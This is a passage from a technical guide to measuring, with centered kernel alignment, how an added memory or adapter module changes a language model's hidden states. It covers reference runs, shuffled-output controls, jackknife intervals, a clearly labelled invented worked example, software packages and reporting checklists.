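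Usama and Chang ran their models in bfloat16 but computed CKA in float32, a more precise format. This is worth copying because the largest bfloat16 number below 1 is about 0.996, so a score of 0.999 would round to 1.

At each position, the researcher computes debiased CKA and a measure that uses the coordinates, such as relative displacement. For separately trained models, which share no coordinates, neighbour overlap can replace the coordinate-based measure. In *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) recommend using several measures where possible and seeing which conclusions hold for all of them. To show how much the choice matters, they describe one system that uses 99% of its neurons for signal A and 1% for signal B, and another that does the reverse. Regression treats the two as identical, while representational similarity analysis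 treats them as very different.

In an on/off comparison, the layers before the insertion point can be used to check the code, because the module shouldn't affect them. Their CKA must be 1, apart from rounding error. CKA ignores shifts and rotations, so the largest difference between corresponding entries of the two activation matrices should also be at rounding level. If the check fails, the rows may be out of order, dropout (random switching-off of features, meant only for training) may still be active, or the "off" switch may have disabled something else. LoRA and adapters often sit in every layer, which leaves no earlier layers to check, so the researcher can switch on only the modules from the middle layer upwards and check the layers below.

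### Building the no-change reference

A CKA of 0.98 could indicate a large effect or none at all, depending on how much the score varies for reasons unrelated to the module. Each comparison needs its own no-change reference to measure that variation.

When comparing the model with the module on and off, the researcher also repeats the "off" run with a different batch size or graphics card and compares it with the original "off" run. The scores should be extremely close to 1, but this is worth measuring. In a mixture-of-experts host, for example, a rounding difference can occasionally send a token to another expert and change its hidden state a lot. Two runs on the same rows should score higher than the 0.997 that Usama and Chang measured between split halves, because splitting the data probably causes most of that difference from 1.

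In a before/after comparison, training changes the host even without a module, so the researcher also fine-tunes the same starting model without the module, on the same data and for the same number of steps, and compares it with the original. Only a change larger than this one can count as an effect of adding the module. If the host is frozen, the on/off reference applies instead.

When the baseline and the model with the module are trained separately, the researcher trains further baselines with other random seeds and compares the baselines with each other. Ideally, the researcher also trains several models with the module, since they vary between seeds too.

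Training runs are expensive, but a few of them support only weak statistical claims. With three reference runs, the run with the module will show a larger change than all of them a quarter of the time, even if the module has no effect. Reducing that rate to 5% takes 19 reference runs.

For separately trained models, training several of each kind is more efficient. Suppose a researcher trains three baselines and three models with a memory, then measures how far layers appear to shift between every pair. There are 20 ways to label three of the six models as the ones with the memory. If the true labelling gives the largest average shift, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. With one model of each kind, there are only two labellings, so the p-value can't be below 0.5 however large the shift is. The need for several models of each kind is a good reason to run the test on small models first.

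### Controls for what the module adds

Comparison with the no-change reference can show that a module had an effect, but adding almost anything to the residual stream has an effect. The test also needs other controls to show whether the content the module adds matters.

| Control | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| The module's outputs, shuffled among tokens | The set of added vectors | The match between vector and token |
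| Random vectors of equal length | The size of the addition at each token | The match and the directions |
| An untrained module | The design and the insertion point | Everything the module learned |
| A trained module of equal size without a memory | The training data, insertion point and number of parameters | The lookup |

Shuffling is the most useful of these for an on/off comparison. The researcher should exchange vectors between texts, since vectors from the same text share its topic. The exchange should cover every position, not just the recorded ones, because attention carries the vectors' effects to other tokens. Shuffling the retrieved vectors before the gate lets the module reject them, whereas shuffling the gated outputs sends the wrong vectors to the host at full strength.

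Random vectors are a weaker control than they seem. Let $\epsilon$ be the size of the addition relative to the centred hidden states, $\gamma$ the host's participation ratio and $D$ its width. Random vectors that point equally in all directions give

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(2\epsilon^2+\epsilon^4)\,\gamma/D}}$$

With $\epsilon=0.3$, $\gamma=50$ and $D=2048$, this is 0.998, compared with the earlier 0.84 for an equally large addition in a single new direction. Trained modules usually write to far fewer directions than random vectors do, so almost any trained module would look unusual if random vectors were the only control. Shuffling the module's outputs avoids this problem because it preserves their directions.

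An untrained LoRA module outputs zero, so the researcher has to give it random weights and scale them until its output is as large as the trained module's. For a lookup memory, the informative untrained version is a table of random numbers that stays frozen while the rest of the model trains, as in the image-generation experiment, because randomising the table after training mostly measures disruption to the model.

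Matching parameter counts can be difficult for a lookup memory, which holds many parameters but reads few of them for each token. In a host model of width 2,048, an adapter made of two matrices would need an inner layer of about 49,000 features to match a memory of 200 million parameters, and it would use all its parameters on every token. The test may therefore need two controls, one that matches the memory's parameter count and one that matches its computation.

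### Intervals and the number of layers searched

Researchers usually put an interval around a score with the bootstrap, in which they draw a new sample from the old one with replacement, recompute the score and repeat this many times. If each text contributes several tokens, they must draw whole texts, as with shuffling.

But the bootstrap brings back nearly all the bias that debiasing removes. A text drawn twice produces identical rows, and the debiased estimator still compares them with each other. A bootstrap sample of $n$ texts contains on average $n-1$ of these comparisons, counting each pair in both orders, which is almost as many as the $n$ diagonal entries that the estimator leaves out. For two unrelated representations with 200 texts and a participation ratio of 50, the bootstrap scores would centre on about 0.2 instead of 0.

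The jackknife avoids this because it only leaves texts out. The researcher divides the texts into $G$ groups, computes the score $\hat\theta_{(g)}$ without group $g$, and averages these scores to get $\bar\theta$. The standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{G-1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\big(\hat\theta_{(g)}-\bar\theta\big)^2}$$

To compare a module with its shuffled control, the researcher should compute the difference between their scores each time a group is left out. Both scores come from the same texts, so much of the sampling error cancels. The bootstrap is still suitable for a design like Usama and Chang's, which computes one CKA score per query and averages the scores, because drawing a query twice repeats its score in the average without changing the score itself.

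None of these intervals covers variation between training runs, however many texts there are.

A researcher who has not named one layer in advance must also correct for testing several. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error rate by the number of layers tested. For 14 layers and an overall rate of 5%, a difference has to exceed about 2.9 standard errors instead of 1.96. This threshold is cautious because neighbouring layers tend to vary together. Gröger and colleagues, who compared many pairs of models, controlled the less strict false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the positive results.

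### An example with invented scores

**The results in this example are invented.** A researcher attaches a lookup memory to a frozen language model with 24 layers and a width of 2,048. The memory adds its output just before layer 12. The claim is that the memory rearranges the hidden states in a way that depends on which vector each token receives. The researcher takes one token from each of 2,000 new texts and divides the texts into 50 groups for the jackknife.

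| Position | CKA, on/off | Displacement, on/off | CKA, shuffled outputs | CKA, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layers 1–11 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Just after the memory | 0.962 | 0.30 | 0.976 | 0.998 |
| After layer 12 | 0.955 | 0.33 | 0.972 | 0.997 |
| After layer 18 | 0.900 | 0.42 | 0.968 | 0.996 |
| After layer 24 | 0.930 | 0.38 | 0.975 | 0.998 |

The CKA scores are debiased, and the displacements are relative to the centred "off" states. Two "off" runs with different batch sizes have a CKA of 1.000 and a displacement of 0.002 after layer 18.

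The early layers pass the code check, and the later changes are far larger than the no-change reference, so the memory clearly has an effect. The shuffled outputs account for much of this effect, which would look large at every position if compared only with the random vectors. The difference between the real and shuffled outputs has a standard error of 0.006 at each position. Because the researcher searched 14 positions, a difference must exceed about 0.017 to count as significant. The difference is 0.014 at the insertion point, just under the threshold after layer 12, and 0.068 after layer 18. The later layers therefore respond differently when the vectors match their tokens, which supports the claim.

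If the participation ratio is 50, debiasing hardly matters, and raw CKA after layer 18 would be 0.902. But if the 2,048 features were uncorrelated, raw CKA would be about 0.95, which would make the drop look half as large.

Switching the memory off raises the prediction loss by 0.05 nats per token, and shuffling its outputs raises it by 0.30. Because the host is frozen, the "off" run is the original model, so the memory improves on that model by 0.05. The larger increase from shuffling shows that the wrong vectors make the host's predictions worse than no vectors at all.

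Finally, the researcher trains an ordinary adapter with the same number of parameters at the same place. Switching it on lowers CKA after layer 18 to 0.91 and improves the loss by 0.04 nats. The two modules' loss improvements differ by only 0.01 nats, which could easily be chance because each module was trained only once. The results support the claim about the hidden states, but they don't show that looking up stored vectors works better than adding any other trained module.

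### Software and reporting

"CKA" can refer to any of several measures. In *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024) needed 12 names to distinguish the versions of CKA in the code accompanying five papers. The versions differed in the kernel, the HSIC estimator and the final form of the score. They gave widely varying results on the same two datasets, and no simple rescaling converts one version into another. The final form alone can confuse readers, because a CKA of 0.90 becomes 0.10 in a paper that reports 1 − CKA and 0.45 in one that reports the angle whose cosine is CKA.

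Cloos and colleagues maintain a Python collection of about 100 similarity measures from 14 packages. The measures' names include details such as the kernel and HSIC estimator, as in `cka-kernel_linear-hsic_gretton-score`. Researchers can register their own function and compare its output with existing versions.

Other packages document their versions too, but their defaults and warnings need attention:

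- You, in *Measures of Representational Similarity Across Models*, documents an R package, repsim, with three HSIC estimators. Its example calls the CKA function without naming a kernel and labels the result RBF, so anyone who wants linear CKA should ask for it explicitly. *repsim (Python)* is a parallel version.
- *Centered Kernel Alignment in PyTorch* covers the raw, unbiased and minibatch formulas. It warns users not to expect the package to work for every model, so extracting the hidden states separately may be safer.
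- Shesha's *Similarity API* has separate functions for standard and debiased CKA. With fewer than four examples, the debiased function returns the standard score, which could slip into an average over batches if the last batch is very small. The documentation recommends debiasing for samples below 100, but wide layers can need it with thousands of examples.
- *Demo code for "Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited"* has a debiased option, with a note that CKA may still be biased (the small ratio bias mentioned earlier).

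With any package, a few tests with known answers catch most mistakes. A matrix compared with a rotated and rescaled copy of itself must score 1. The earlier four-input case at $s=2$ must give 0.922 with standard linear CKA. The earlier random matrices, with 200 rows and 8,192 columns, should score about 0.976 with the standard version and close to 0 with the debiased one. Real hidden states should also score close to 0 with the debiased version if the researcher shuffles the rows of one matrix. Murphy and colleagues recommend this control alongside random data.

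For the written report, Muttenthaler and colleagues divide any such study into five parts, which also work as a checklist here:

- **Data:** the source and number of texts, the rule for choosing tokens, and the number of tokens per text.
- **Systems:** the host, the module, the comparison, and the number of training runs and seeds.
- **Measurements:** the layers, whether the states come from before or after normalisation, and the number format.
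- **Embeddings:** anything done to the hidden states before the comparison, such as removing outlier features or standardising.
- **Alignment function:** the kernel and any bandwidth, the HSIC estimator, the batch size and the final form of the score.

This list should also include any adjustment for similarity among the inputs. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) notes that subtracting the inputs' contribution from a kernel matrix leaves a matrix that is no longer a valid kernel, so the ordinary HSIC formula does not apply to it directly.

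*MIRCID* (2026), a drug research paper, is a good example to follow for the last two items. It specifies both of its kernels, gives the full debiased formula and states that it used standardised, held-out data without reducing the number of features. It sets the RBF bandwidth from the training data, so the test examples cannot influence it. It also warns that a negative score does not prove that two representations are independent.

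A single plot should show the scores for all recorded layers, not just the most striking one, along with the no-change reference and the controls.

### What each pattern of results supports

The conclusions below apply to the texts and tokens in the test, and "reference" means the no-change reference for that comparison.

| Comparison | Pattern of results | Strongest justified conclusion |
|---|---|---|
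| On/off | Layers before the insertion differ | None: the code or the set-up has an error |
| On/off | Displacement and CKA both match the reference | The module has no measurable effect on the recorded states |
| On/off | Displacement exceeds the reference, but CKA does not fall below it | The module moves the hidden states. It may still change the output |
| On/off | CKA falls below the reference, and equally far with shuffled outputs | The module rearranges the states, but there is no evidence that it matters which token receives which vector |
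| On/off | CKA differs between real and shuffled outputs, but predictions do not | The rearrangement depends on which token receives which vector, with no sign that the predictions do |
| On/off | CKA differs from the shuffled control, and predictions get worse with the module off or shuffled | The model relies on receiving the right vectors. If the host stayed frozen, the module also improves on the original model |
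| On/off, several training runs | The memory also improves predictions more than a matched module without one | The memory contributes something beyond extra trained parameters |
| Before/after | CKA falls no further than after training without the module | Ordinary training is enough to explain the change |
| Before/after | CKA falls further than in every one of many reference runs | Training with the module changes the model more. An on/off run must separate the module's output from changes in the host's weights |
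| Separately trained | Scores between the two kinds of model match those between baselines | There is no evidence that the module affects what the model learns to represent |
| Separately trained | Scores between the two kinds of model are consistently lower, over several seeds of each | Training with the module leads to different representations, for reasons the scores do not identify |
| Separately trained | Layers match later baseline layers, by more than baselines differ from each other | Representations like those of later baseline layers appear earlier. Whether the remaining layers do extra work is still open |
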